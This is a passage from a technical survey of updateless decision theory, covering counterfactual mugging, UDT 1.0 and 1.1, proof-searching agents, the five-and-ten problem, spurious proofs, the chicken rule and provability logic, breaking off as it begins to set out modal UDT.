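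(3/8) log₂ q + (5/8) log₂(1 − q)

The slope of this expression is zero when (3/8)/q = (5/8)/(1 − q), which gives q = 3/8. A Bayesian who conditioned on the two draws would give the same probability. In Dai's sample run, the predictions begin 0.5, 0.444, 0.375, 0.429, and the final score is about −7.98. An agent that ignored the draws and always answered 0.5 would score −10.

The two methods come apart when a program depends on the agent's answer to an input that the program itself never supplies.

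### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes an honest Predictor that tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands one way, the Predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands the other way, the Predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it forecasts that the agent would have paid the $100 when asked. The agent first learns of this when the Predictor appears, says the agent has lost the toss, and asks for the $100.

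Nesov's Predictor asks on tails, while Dai's asks on heads. In Dai's version the agent starts with $100, and the world-program amounts to this:

```
def world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "give":
        balance -= 100
    if coin == "tails" and forecast(S, "heads") == "give":
        balance += 10000
    return balance
```

The agent gives equal weight to world("heads") and world("tails"), and treats dollars as utility. With a perfect Predictor, the results are:

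| S("heads") | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An agent that updates on seeing heads discards the tails column, compares 0 with 100, and refuses to pay. A UDT agent can't discard that column, because world("tails") contains a forecast of S("heads") and so depends on what S returns for "heads". It compares 5,050 with 100 and pays.

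The Predictor need not be very good. Suppose it forecasts correctly with probability p, whichever answer the agent gives. An agent that gives then has nothing after heads and, on average, 100 + 10,000p after tails. One that refuses has 100 after heads and 100 + 10,000(1 − p) after tails, since the Predictor sometimes rewards it by mistake. Weighting each side of the coin by one half:

give: 50 + 5,000p

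refuse: 100 + 5,000(1 − p) = 5,100 − 5,000p

Giving is better when 10,000p > 5,050, so p must exceed 0.505.

A biased coin makes the verdict more striking. *SUDT*, a post that sets out a simplified form of the theory, considers a coin that has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads but lands heads anyway. If a perfect Predictor then asked for $100, a UDT agent would pay as long as the reward on tails was more than about ten cents, because at ten cents the expected gain (0.999 × $0.10) roughly equals the expected loss (0.001 × $100).

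### Failing to coordinate with oneself

The original algorithm, which Dai later named UDT 1.0, chooses an output for the input it has actually received. Even if the agent does this well for every input, its choices may not add up to the best policy, although Dai had assumed they would.

LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a simple case. An experimenter tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. The best policy is to take $20 whichever way the coin lands.

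If the coin lands heads, a UDT 1.0 agent must estimate what it would do on tails to evaluate its options. Let q be the probability that its counterpart on tails takes $10, and suppose the agent thinks its own choice has no bearing on q. Then taking $10 is worth 10q on average and taking $20 is worth 20(1 − q), so the agent takes $10 if q > 2/3. In that case the counterpart, which has the same prior and reasons the same way, also takes $10. Both predict each other correctly but end up with half of what they could have had.

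An agent whose mathematical intuition linked the two choices would take $20. But in February 2010 Dai described a game in which that kind of link doesn't help. A Predictor tells the agent that it has been copied and that the copies are numbered 1 and 2. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating with the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing.

If copy 1 choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry copy 1 choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If copy 1 choosing A instead implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry copy 1 choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A. Both options then appear to be worth $10, so copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so neither gets anything.

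A designer could make version 1.0 succeed by supplying a mathematical intuition subroutine under which A comes out best for copy 1 and B comes out best for copy 2. The agent would then collect the money, but only because the designer had already solved the game and written the answer into the subroutine.

Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, puts the input aside and compares policies. In McAllister's notation, the expected utility of a policy f is:

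EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent followed f on every input. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest total, and only then looks at its input X and returns f*(X). If it remembers f*, it never has to calculate an expected utility again. In both games there are four policies to compare:

| Coin game: choice on heads, on tails | Payoff | Copying game: choice of copy 1, copy 2 | Payoff to each |
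|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $10 | $10 | A, A | $0 |
| $20, $20 | $20 | B, B | $0 |
| $10, $20 | $0 | A, B | $10 |
| $20, $10 | $0 | B, A | $10 |

In the coin game, $20 on both sides is the single best policy. In the copying game, two policies tie for best, but both copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way. If they choose "A, B", copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

This only works because the copies are identical. Two agents with different code might list the policies in different orders, break the tie differently and both choose A. People would probably match 1 with A and 2 with B, but labels such as a spade and a club have no obvious order. Dai had no general solution for agents with different programs, let alone different preferences. He suspected that reasoning about logical links might never be enough to produce a good and fair outcome among such agents, since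 it had failed even with two copies of one agent.

Comparing policies also takes a lot of computation. An agent with a ten-bit input has 1,024 possible inputs, and if it has two actions, it must compare 2¹⁰²⁴ policies. An agent that can't put a limit on its future memory can't write down a finite list of its policies.

### Should the agent pay?

Both versions of UDT pay in counterfactual mugging, and many people find this absurd. Nesov himself raises the objection that the coin has already landed, handing over the $100 changes nothing else, and the agent will never meet the Predictor again. He also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in almost all branches of a quantum universe, so the payment seems to help nobody who exists, even in other branches.

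In this respect the case is harder than Newcomb's problem or Parfit's hitchhiker. People who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, and hitchhikers who pay have survived. But everyone who pays this Predictor ends up $100 poorer than someone who refuses in the same position. Judging an agent by how its users fare supports paying only if one also counts the users for whom the coin landed the other way.

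One reply appeals to prior commitment. Before the toss, an agent that knew of the arrangement would expect to gain $4,950 from being disposed to pay, so it would sign a contract under which it loses $1,000 if it later refuses. Nesov's agent never had the chance to sign one, but a commenter on his post argued that this makes no difference, because if you want to be the sort of person who pays in a certain situation, you have to pay when it arises. Causal decision theorists can answer, as they do in Newcomb's problem, that a disposition may be worth having even if acting on it is a mistake.

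Philosophers have had a related debate about agents who cannot bind themselves in advance. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne presented cases in which standard decision theory leads such agents through a series of choices to disaster. They argued that this doesn't count against a decision rule if the agents would have avoided the disaster had they been able to bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, shows that this defence has surprising implications for other disputes in decision theory and argues for rejecting it. Under his own proposal, cohesive decision theory, agents should do what they would have bound themselves to do. This is close to UDT, though it doesn't model the agent as a program whose output others may compute.

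A second reply is that refusing makes an agent dynamically inconsistent. LessWrong defines this as strictly preferring, when offered an early commitment, a different choice from the one the agent would make in the moment. If the Predictor makes its forecast by scanning the agent and simulating it, the theories would commit as follows:

| When the agent decides | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
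| Before the scan | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| After the scan, before seeing the coin | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| After seeing the coin | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

Only UDT gives the same answer before the scan, after the scan, and after the agent sees the coin. A CDT agent's commitment can affect the simulation if it is made before the scan. Afterwards the forecast is fixed, and a promise to pay just costs $50 on average. An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence about the forecast until it sees the coin, after which the forecast no longer matters to it.

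The same preference for consistency leads a UDT agent to carry out some threats even when doing so leaves it worse off. Suppose Alice warns Bob that if he steals from her, she will hunt him down and beat him up, and he steals something small anyway. Under standard game theory, she should let it go, since revenge would now only cost her more. Standard game theory also rules out any plan that relies on a threat she wouldn't want to carry out when the time came. But suppose the theft costs her $100 and revenge another $900, and that Bob steals from forgiving people half the time but from vengeful people only once in a hundred. Being forgiving costs her $50 on average and being vengeful costs $10, so under UDT she should take revenge on the rare occasion when he steals.

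Critics can grant that UDT is consistent and ask why that should matter here. How the coin landed is relevant information, and people often revise their plans when they learn something relevant. An agent that cares only about worlds compatible with what it has seen has coherent preferences at each moment. Its earlier self had different preferences and would have wanted to prevent the change, but its present self doesn't object to it. The disagreement is over whether the present self is making a mistake or just has different interests, and pointing out that its preferences changed doesn't settle that.

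A symmetrical version of the game gives defenders of paying a better argument. Whichever way the coin lands, the Predictor asks for $100, and then pays $10,000 if it forecasts that the agent would have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays is certain to gain $9,900, while one that never pays gets nothing, so the payer no longer has an unlucky branch where it regrets its policy. However, this version is closer to Newcomb's problem. The forecast is already in place when the Predictor asks, so a causal decision theorist will say that refusing leaves the agent $100 better off whatever the forecast was.

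Dai's broader picture suggests another reply. He recommends treating every mathematical structure as possibly real, following Max Tegmark's hypothesis that all structures that exist mathematically also exist physically. If Tegmark's hypothesis is right, a universe where the coin landed the other way is as real as this one, and the payment does help somebody. This reply depends on a good deal of metaphysics, and it doesn't cover a Predictor that uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

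Some people prefer to justify paying without caring about other worlds, on the grounds that the agent might be the simulation, in which case its choice earns the reward. According to LessWrong, CDT and EDT agents can then agree with UDT, much as Neal argued for one-boxing. But this reasoning can lead to a bad bet. Suppose the price is $101, the reward is $100, and the Predictor runs two simulations whenever it makes a forecast. An agent that counts instances thinks it has a two-thirds chance of being a simulation, compares 2 × 100 with 1 × 101, and pays. Over many games it loses an average of 50 cents a round. UDT refuses because half of $100 is less than half of $101.

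UDT's answer depends heavily on the prior. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second Predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse the first. Suppose an agent is about to open a box that contains the second Predictor with probability s and the first with probability 1 − s. Being a payer is worth $4,950(1 − s) on average, and being a refuser is worth $10,000s, so paying is better only if s is below about 0.33. A strictly updateless agent that opens the box and finds the first Predictor still uses the value of s from before it looked. If s was 0.4, it refuses to pay, even though it now knows that the second Predictor isn't there. Defenders can fairly say that a Predictor that rewards refusal is much less likely than the one in front of them, but that claim depends on a prior that somebody has to choose.

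### The missing subroutine

All these calculations assume that the agent knows how forecasts would change if its output did. In Dai's algorithm, that knowledge comes from the mathematical intuition M. Let g be the probability M assigns to a forecast of "give" supposing S("heads") is "give", and let r be the probability it assigns to the same forecast supposing S("heads") is "refuse". The expected balances are 50 + 5,000g for giving and 100 + 5,000r for refusing, so the agent gives if g − r is greater than 0.01. If M treats the forecast as fixed, g and r are equal and the UDT agent refuses, just as a CDT agent would.

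Dai's theory doesn't specify which values of g and r are right or, as McAllister points out, how much of the programs' source code M can inspect. Formally, M's probabilities only have to be nonnegative and sum to 1 for each supposition. A subroutine could meet that requirement while predicting that $5,000,000 would appear whenever the agent refused. UDT 1.1 leaves this gap, since it needs M to predict what would happen under each policy the agent is not going to follow.

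How someone writes the world-program can also decide the answer in advance. In Newcomb's problem, the Predictor might run a fixed program S1 with the same code as S. If the agent supposes that S returned something else while S1's output stayed the same, it will take both boxes. If it supposes that both outputs changed, it will take one. The choice therefore still depends on how M handles subjunctive dependence, which Dai's formula gives no rule for recognising.

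M must also account for what the agent knows about itself. According to the LessWrong entry, an agent starts with some knowledge of its actions but can't have full knowledge, because the calculation is supposed to produce them. People know, for instance, that they are unlikely to walk into a wall. The entry quotes a remark by Soares that Dai doesn't endorse FDT's use of causal graphs here, and hopes that conditioning on probabilities that reflect logical uncertainty will give the right suppositions. Other researchers replaced M with a search for formal proofs.

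## Finding consequences by proof, and how proofs mislead

Dai's algorithm didn't specify how an agent should work out what would follow from each of its possible outputs. One way is to search for proofs. Soares and Fallenstein examine this and causal graphs as two ways to formalise counterpossible reasoning. A proof-searching agent doesn't need a graph, because it can derive from source code how the world depends on its output. But it supposes each possible output in turn, and all but one of those suppositions are false. A false supposition implies everything, so the agent's choice can depend on which proofs it finds first.

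### An agent that searches for proofs

*What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) describes a simple agent of this kind. The agent program A() returns an action, and the world-program U() returns a payoff. Both programs are deterministic, and the agent has their source code. Newcomb's problem with a perfect Predictor is the earlier world() program with A() in place of S(X).

The agent examines every PA proof up to a fixed maximum length and lists each theorem of the form:

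A() = a → U() = u

The agent then takes the action a with the highest u on its list. In Newcomb's problem, "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000" have short proofs that use only the code of U, so the agent takes one box. If U called a different program that PA could prove equivalent to A, the agent would derive the same theorems with slightly longer proofs.

Since the agent returns 1, the sentence "A() = 2 → U() = 5,000,000" is also true, but the agent won't prove it if PA is sound. If it did, and 5,000,000 were the highest payoff on its list, it would return 2, take both boxes, and receive only 1,000, so PA would have proved something false. More generally, the agent takes the action with the highest payoff on its list, so if PA is sound, the agent gets that payoff. Spurious theorems about other actions can appear on the list, but only with payoffs too low to change the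 choice.

The agent's run is finite, so PA proves A() = 1, and therefore A() ≠ 2. But the agent acts before it can find this out. No proof of A() ≠ 2 can be much shorter than the maximum length, because "A() = 2 → U() = 5,000,000" follows from it in a few more steps.

A commenter on Slepnev's post pointed out that this argument doesn't establish what the rejected action would have yielded. Suppose the search finds "A() = 1 → U() = 5" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000". Then the agent takes action 2 and gets 1,000, but it doesn't follow that action 1 would have yielded 5.

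The maximum proof length is also a problem. If it is too low, the agent may miss the proof of the best payoff, and Slepnev (2011) observes in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* that nothing in the world-program determines what the limit should be. The agent could instead search without a limit and stop after finding a payoff for each action, but it would then rely on the first theorem it finds about each action rather than the highest payoff, so it would lose the guarantee.

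### The five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. U() returns 5 if A() = 5 and 10 if A() = 10. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how an agent that uses one theorem for each action can end up taking the $5. The derivation goes roughly as follows, where □ again means "PA proves that":

| Line | What PA proves | Why |
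|---|---|---|
| 1 | A() = 5 → U() = 5 | The code of U |
| 2 | □(A() = 5 → U() = 5) | PA can check the proof of line 1 |
| 3* | The agent finds "A() = 5 → U() = 5" | The agent's search order |
| 4 | □(A() = 5) → □(A() ≠ 10) | The agent returns only one value |
| 5 | □(A() = 5) → □(A() = 10 → U() = 0) | A false premise implies anything |
| 6* | □(A() = 5) → the agent finds "A() = 10 → U() = 0" | The agent's search order |
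| 7 | □(A() = 5) → A() = 5 | By lines 3 and 6, the agent compares 5 with 0 |
| 8 | A() = 5 | Löb's theorem, from line 7 |

Lines 4 to 7 only describe what would happen if PA proved that the agent takes the $5, or A() = 5. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove this. It therefore also proves that taking the $10 leads to a payoff of 0, and the agent acts on that theorem.

The starred lines go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it". Line 6 requires PA to prove that if "A() = 10 → U() = 0" has a proof, the agent reaches it before any proof that assigns the $10 a different payoff. Line 3 requires a similar fact about the $5. These facts depend on the agent's search order, and the agent gets into trouble because it knows that order. The facts can't hold for every order. If they also held with the two bills exchanged, PA would prove A() = 10 as well and would be inconsistent.

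*Embedded Agency* has a version that needs less knowledge of this kind. The agent searches at length for a single theorem that gives the payoffs of both actions, with each payoff drawn from {0, 5, 10}. It takes the $5 if it finds one in which the $5 pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". If P has a proof, the agent finds it, given enough time, and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true, and so is the second half, because A() = 10 is false. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. An agent that searches for long enough therefore takes the $5.

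The example is slightly unfair, as *Embedded Agency* admits, because finding a proof can only lead this agent to take the $5. A fairer agent would check short proofs first and take whichever action the first proof supports. It would take the $10, but only because this world is so simple that the true payoffs of both actions follow almost immediately from the code.

### A valid proof that costs $5

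Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) illustrates the problem with an agent that receives a proof from outside. The agent checks the proof, and if it validly proves that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise the agent chooses an action by its own methods, which may be excellent.

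```
def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10

def A(proof):
    for a in actions:
        if proof validly shows, for some payoff u, both
           "A(Q()) = a → U() = u" and "A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u":
            return a
    # otherwise, decide by other means
```

The program Q supplies the proof. Slepnev needs a program because a proof can't contain a full copy of itself, but a program can refer to its own output. Let X be the sentence "if A(Q()) = 1 then U() = 5, and if A(Q()) ≠ 1 then U() ≤ 5". Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns it.

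1. Suppose X has a proof. Q finds it and passes it to the agent.
2. The proof is valid, so the agent returns 1, and U() is 5.
3. The first half of X is then true. The second half is also true, because its premise is false. So X is true.
4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem, it proves X.

Q therefore finds a proof of X, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10. Every step of the proof is valid, so checking it more carefully wouldn't help. The theorem's claim that no other action yields more than 5 is true only because the agent believes it.

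Q is malicious, but Slepnev shows that the same thing could happen by accident. Suppose U performs a long, complicated computation before returning 10. A natural proof that action 2 is best has to follow that computation to its end. The spurious proof for action 1 can skip it, because it depends only on the agent taking action 1. A more complicated computation therefore makes the natural proof longer but leaves the spurious one about the same length, so a search that starts with actions likely to have short proofs may reach the spurious proof first. If U returned 0 instead of 10 after the computation, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right action.

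A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested filtering out such proofs by treating "if P then Q" as spurious if the shortest proof of "not P", or of Q, is shorter than the shortest proof of the conditional. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer. The same reader wondered whether a conditional is trustworthy if its proof doesn't use the code of A, as in Newcomb's problem. That may be sufficient, but it is too strict as a general requirement, because the agent doesn't receive the world's code divided into A and everything else, and it may need to examine its own code to recognise a copy of itself.

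### The chicken rule

Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov found a repair that removes the length limit without having to say which proofs are spurious. It requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program will ever stop. The agent uses it only to find out whether PA proves a given sentence, by asking whether a program that searches for a proof would stop. No computer can answer all such questions. With the oracle, the agent follows three steps:

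1. For each action a in turn, ask whether PA proves A() ≠ a. If it does, take a immediately.
2. For each action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves A() = a → U() = u. If some action has none, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest u.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, also known as "playing chicken with the universe". Nesov had worked it out earlier that year while studying agents without oracles. If PA proved A() ≠ a, the agent would take a, and the theorem would be false. So if PA is sound, it can't rule out any action available to the agent, including those the agent doesn't take, and the agent never uses the rule.

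For Newcomb's problem, the rest of the argument takes two short lemmas.

**Lemma 1.** PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000. Both implications follow from the code of U alone.

**Lemma 2.** If PA is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it proved A() = 1 → U() = 42. With Lemma 1, A() = 1 would then imply that U() is both 42 and 1,000,000, so PA would prove A() ≠ 1. The agent would then take action 1 under the chicken rule, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The same argument works for action 2.

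So in step 2 the agent finds exactly the payoffs 1,000,000 and 1,000, and in step 3 it takes one box. Its search order no longer matters. In the five-and-ten problem, the chicken rule breaks the derivation at line 7. If PA proved A() = 5, it would also prove A() ≠ 10, and the agent would take the $10 before comparing any payoffs, unless PA also proved A() ≠ 5.

The argument can't be carried out entirely in PA. If PA proved A() = 1, it would also prove A() ≠ 2, and the agent would take both boxes. The argument assumes that PA is sound, which PA can't prove, so it needs a stronger theory, such as standard set theory. An ordinary program's run can always be turned into a proof of its output, but this agent's run includes the oracle's answer that no proof of A() ≠ 1 exists, and PA can't prove that answer correct. The agent is still deterministic, and someone reasoning in the stronger theory can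 predict its action, but PA, which the agent uses to evaluate its options, can't prove what that action will be.

This gives a definition of "optimal" that makes sense for a deterministic agent. An action is optimal relative to PA if PA proves a payoff for every action and the payoff it proves for this one is the highest. Whenever such an action exists, the agent takes it. The result also covers a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents, but when the players or their payoffs differ, some actions often have no provable payoff and the agent gives up at step 2. A reader proposed counting those payoffs as zero. Slepnev agreed that the agent would then run but was reluctant to call its choices optimal.

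The rule also seems to offer a theory of logical counterfactuals. Because PA can't refute A() = a for any action a, one can add that sentence to PA as an axiom and get a consistent account of what follows from it. One commenter was excited by this at first, but less so later, since one could get much the same effect by replacing the agent with an equivalent program too opaque to analyse in PA. But that would require finding every place where the world depends on the agent, which is most of the original problem.

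### When the agent knows its search order

Benson-Tilsen considers an agent with the oracle but no chicken rule. In his model, the agent has finitely many actions, and PA can prove the true payoff of each. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether PA proves that the action leads to that payoff, and records the first payoff for which the answer is yes. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, and it knows that it chooses this way.

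The payoff the agent records for an action is always either the true one or the first one on that action's list, so the other payoffs on the list don't matter. If PA proves a false payoff for an action, it also proves the true one, so it proves that the agent doesn't take the action. PA then proves every payoff for that action, and the agent records the first one it tries.

Suppose the true payoffs are again 5 and 10, and the agent first tries the value 5 for the $5 bill and 0 for the $10 bill. If PA proved A() ≠ 10, the agent would record 0 for the $10 bill. It would record 5 for the $5 bill in any case, so it would take the $5. PA therefore proves "if A() ≠ 10 is provable, then A() ≠ 10". By Löb's theorem, PA proves A() ≠ 10, and the agent takes the $5.

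Suppose instead that the agent first tries infinity for both bills. Infinity isn't a real payoff, so PA proves that an action leads to it only if PA also proves that the agent doesn't take that action. If the agent recorded infinity for any action, it would take an action that PA proves it doesn't take, which is impossible if PA is sound. So the agent moves on to the other payoffs, records 5 and 10, and takes the $10.

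For two actions, leaving ties aside, Benson-Tilsen's theorem comes to this. The agent takes the worse action exactly when the first payoff it tries for the better action is lower than both the worse action's true payoff and the first payoff it tries for the worse action. Here are some results for the two bills:

| First payoff tried for the $5 | First payoff tried for the $10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
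| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 4 | $5 |
| 0 | 4 | $10 |
| 10 | 6 | $10 |
| ∞ | ∞ | $10 |

The general theorem uses the same comparison. Here, one action dominates another if its true payoff and its first-tried payoff are both higher than the other's first-tried payoff. An action is safe if it dominates every action with a higher true payoff, and no action with a lower true payoff dominates it. Benson-Tilsen proves that there is always exactly one safe action and that the agent takes it. One can find it by going through the list once and comparing each action with the best so far.

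Trying infinity first amounts to the chicken rule, since the agent checks whether PA rules out the action and takes it if so. Benson-Tilsen argues that no other search order is always safe if the designer doesn't know the true payoffs in advance. The reason is clearest when payoffs have no upper limit. Suppose the lowest first-tried payoff is 100, for action A. If the true payoff of another action, B, is 101, then B dominates A, and the agent never takes A, even if A's true payoff is a million. If there is a highest possible payoff, trying that first for every action is as safe as trying infinity. Modal UDT, a version of the agent written in provability logic, has a similar safeguard because it looks for proofs of the best outcomes first.

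### Objections and other repairs

Benson-Tilsen finds the chicken rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge on purpose. He also doubts whether an agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. In the rule's defence, the agent loses very little knowledge. PA can still prove what each action leads to, but not which action the agent will take. His theorem also suggests that some such ignorance is unavoidable for an agent that can find every proof, though he calls this only "small evidence".

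*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that the rule is easy to get around. Suppose an agent pictures a number if and only if it is about to choose that number. From scans of its brain, one might prove that it will picture only a 5, without first proving anything about its choice. Taking the $10 would mean picturing a 10, which contradicts that proof, so taking the $10 implies any payoff at all. A Predictor's forecast could serve the same role as the picture.

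This objection fails against the oracle version. The two facts about the picture together prove that the agent won't choose 10. The chicken rule applies however this is proved, so the agent would choose 10, and at least one of the supposed facts would be false. The objection is stronger against an agent with limited time, which might act on the absurd payoff before finding the proof that it won't choose 10. The post's broader complaint also stands, because the chicken rule blocks one kind of contradiction but doesn't specify how to construct counterfactuals.

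An agent with a real computer can't consult an oracle, but it can apply a limited chicken rule if its designer knows that the natural proof for each action has at most L steps. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks all proofs of up to slightly more than 2L steps, and if one of them rules out an action, it takes that action. If a spurious payoff also had a proof of at most L steps, combining that proof with the natural proof for the same action would rule out the action within the range already checked. So if the check rules out no action, the agent can safely use the first payoff it finds for each one.

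Another repair, which needs neither an oracle nor a chicken rule, is to search for lower bounds on utility. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* proposes this because even an agent with an oracle can't always tell whether two payoffs are equal when they are arbitrary real numbers. Its agent spends a fixed time searching for theorems of the form "A() = a → U() ≥ u", where u is a fraction, and takes the action with the highest u. If PA is sound, the bound for that action is true, so the agent receives at least that much. In Newcomb's problem, given enough time, it proves that one-boxing yields at least 1,000,000, so it must receive at least that amount, which is possible only if it takes one box.

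Choosing the highest payoff on its list gave Slepnev's 2010 agent the same protection. A commenter suggested replacing the time limit with a more principled rule, under which the agent would find an upper and a lower bound for each action's payoff and act once the ranges no longer overlapped. The post's author replied that this would let spurious proofs back in. If PA quickly proved A() ≠ 1, the agent could conclude that one-boxing pays exactly 0 and two-boxing exactly 1,000, and take both boxes. The commenter's scheme would therefore still need a chicken rule. Slepnev said he had turned to oracles to avoid an arbitrary time limit, so a repair that relies on one brings back the original problem.

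The chicken rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities. According to Benson-Tilsen, such an agent would condition on the statement that it follows a certain policy, and spurious counterfactuals would become a problem of conditioning on something with probability zero. The natural counterpart of the chicken rule is to take any action that has probability zero. But in the framework he considers, which Paul Christiano and others developed to assign probabilities to logical theories, this might only make the action's probability infinitesimal. Uncertainty about the situation doesn't remove the problem either. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong within that 95%.

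A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* showed that it isn't enough to judge probabilities by whether they are higher for true sentences. Suppose action 1 pays 1,000 and action 2 pays 5. A subroutine assigns 99% probability to "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1" and to "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 5". The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. Both sentences are true, the first because the agent never took action 1. Slepnev concluded that a mathematical intuition subroutine could give high probability only to true sentences and still lead the agent to a bad choice.

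One might instead make the agent try every action occasionally, so that it learns what happens. *Embedded Agency* notes that this works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to experiment, and a good way to ensure that is a relative of the chicken rule, under which an agent that becomes too sure of its action takes a different one. Even then, the agent learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action routinely. Suppose someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her source code. The interviewer might overlook a small chance of a random theft, so stealing would look profitable whenever she tried it. But if she stole routinely, she wouldn't get the job.

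A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed that the agent use random replacement only in its reasoning, without acting randomly. The agent supposes that each copy of itself has a small probability p of being replaced by a program that acts at random, and works out what each action leads to as p approaches zero. Suppose the agent expects to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If replacement changes the forecast and the choice independently, one-boxing almost always means that only the choice changed, so the opaque box is empty. If replacement always changes both together, one-boxing means the box is full, so the agent one-boxes. Slepnev accepted that the second version gives the right answer but thought its assumption too strong. It requires knowing in advance which parts of the world are copies of the agent.

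The same requirement limits a simpler repair, which is to evaluate what the world would return if a different program replaced the agent. Benson-Tilsen notes that the agent could do this for every possible policy and get the right payoffs in his model, where the payoff depends only on the action. A program that always returns 10 does return 10, so the supposition is no longer false and the problem from Löb's theorem doesn't arise. Later proposals build this substitution into the agent by giving it an explicit pointer to itself. But if a Predictor has its own copy of the agent's code, replacing the agent doesn't change that copy, and the agent takes both boxes. Benson-Tilsen kept the harder formulation because he wanted to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

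Another of Slepnev's readers suggested imitating how people handle a supposition such as "if Gore had won in 2000". The agent would start with the supposition, add what it knows one item at a time in a fixed order, and discard any item it finds to contradict what it has already accepted. For the $10 bill, it would begin with A() = 10, then add the laws of the formal system, then the world apart from A, and finally its own source code, which it would have to reject. Slepnev liked the idea of an ordering but said nobody knew how to separate "the world apart from A" from the rest. When he asked what should determine the order, the reader called it "a really difficult question" and offered only a preference for general laws over particular facts.

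## What provability logic guarantees and rules out

Predicting what a proof-searching agent will do from its source code requires tracking search order and proof lengths. Provability logic ignores these details and describes only which sentences PA proves. This suits agents with a halting oracle, since they can find out whether any sentence has a proof. A few lines of calculation are often enough to work out what such an agent will do, and there are general theorems about which decision problems it handles well.

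### Sentences about their own provability

The formulas of provability logic combine the ordinary connectives with letters that stand for sentences, the symbols ⊤ (a trivial truth) and ⊥ (a contradiction), and the box □, which again means "PA proves that". So □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ means that it is consistent. The standard system, GL, takes its name from Gödel and Löb. It adds two axioms to ordinary propositional logic:

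□(A → B) → (□A → □B)

□(□A → A) → □A

The first holds because PA can combine proofs, and the second is Löb's theorem. A further rule lets us infer □A from a proof of A.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the fixed point theorem as the main result about GL. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved it independently in 1975. If the letter p occurs only inside boxes in a formula A(p), then there is a formula B, without p, for which GL proves B ↔ A(B). Any two such formulas B are provably equivalent.

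A simplified form of the possible worlds that logicians use for GL, with levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, shows why. A formula □A is true at a level if A is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every boxed formula is true there, including □⊥. Level 0 doesn't describe the real natural numbers, but PA can't rule it out, because PA can't prove its own consistency. If p occurs only inside boxes, the value of A(p) at each level depends only on the values of p at lower levels. The equation p ↔ A(p) therefore fixes p at level 0, then at level 1, and so on. Without the boxes this can fail, since p ↔ ¬p has no solution and every sentence solves p ↔ p.

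The levels are useful for calculation because PA proves a formula without letters exactly when the formula is true at every level. The formula's value also stops changing after some level, and this final value is its actual truth value.

Gödel's sentence "I am not provable" solves the equation p ↔ ¬□p. At level 0, □p is true, so p is false. At every higher level, □p is false because p is false at level 0, so p is true. The formula ¬□⊥, which expresses the consistency of PA, has the same values at every level, so Gödel's sentence is equivalent to it.

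### Solving for the agent and the world together

*From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to turn an agent and its world into formulas of this kind. Aᵢ means that the agent takes action i, and Uⱼ means that it gets outcome j, with outcomes numbered from best to worst. The world's formulas specify when each outcome occurs, and the agent's formulas specify when the agent takes each action.

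The world's formulas may refer to the agent's action directly, because the world can run the agent. The agent's formulas may refer to the world only inside boxes, because running the world would require the agent's own answer. Substituting the world's formulas into the agent's therefore puts every reference to the agent's own action inside a box. The fixed point theorem then guarantees exactly one solution for what the agent does and what it gets. A modal decision theory is any rule for choosing actions whose formulas refer to the world only inside boxes.

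Modal UDT, which Slepnev introduced, is the following rule:

```
for each outcome j, from best to worst:
    for each action i, in a fixed order:
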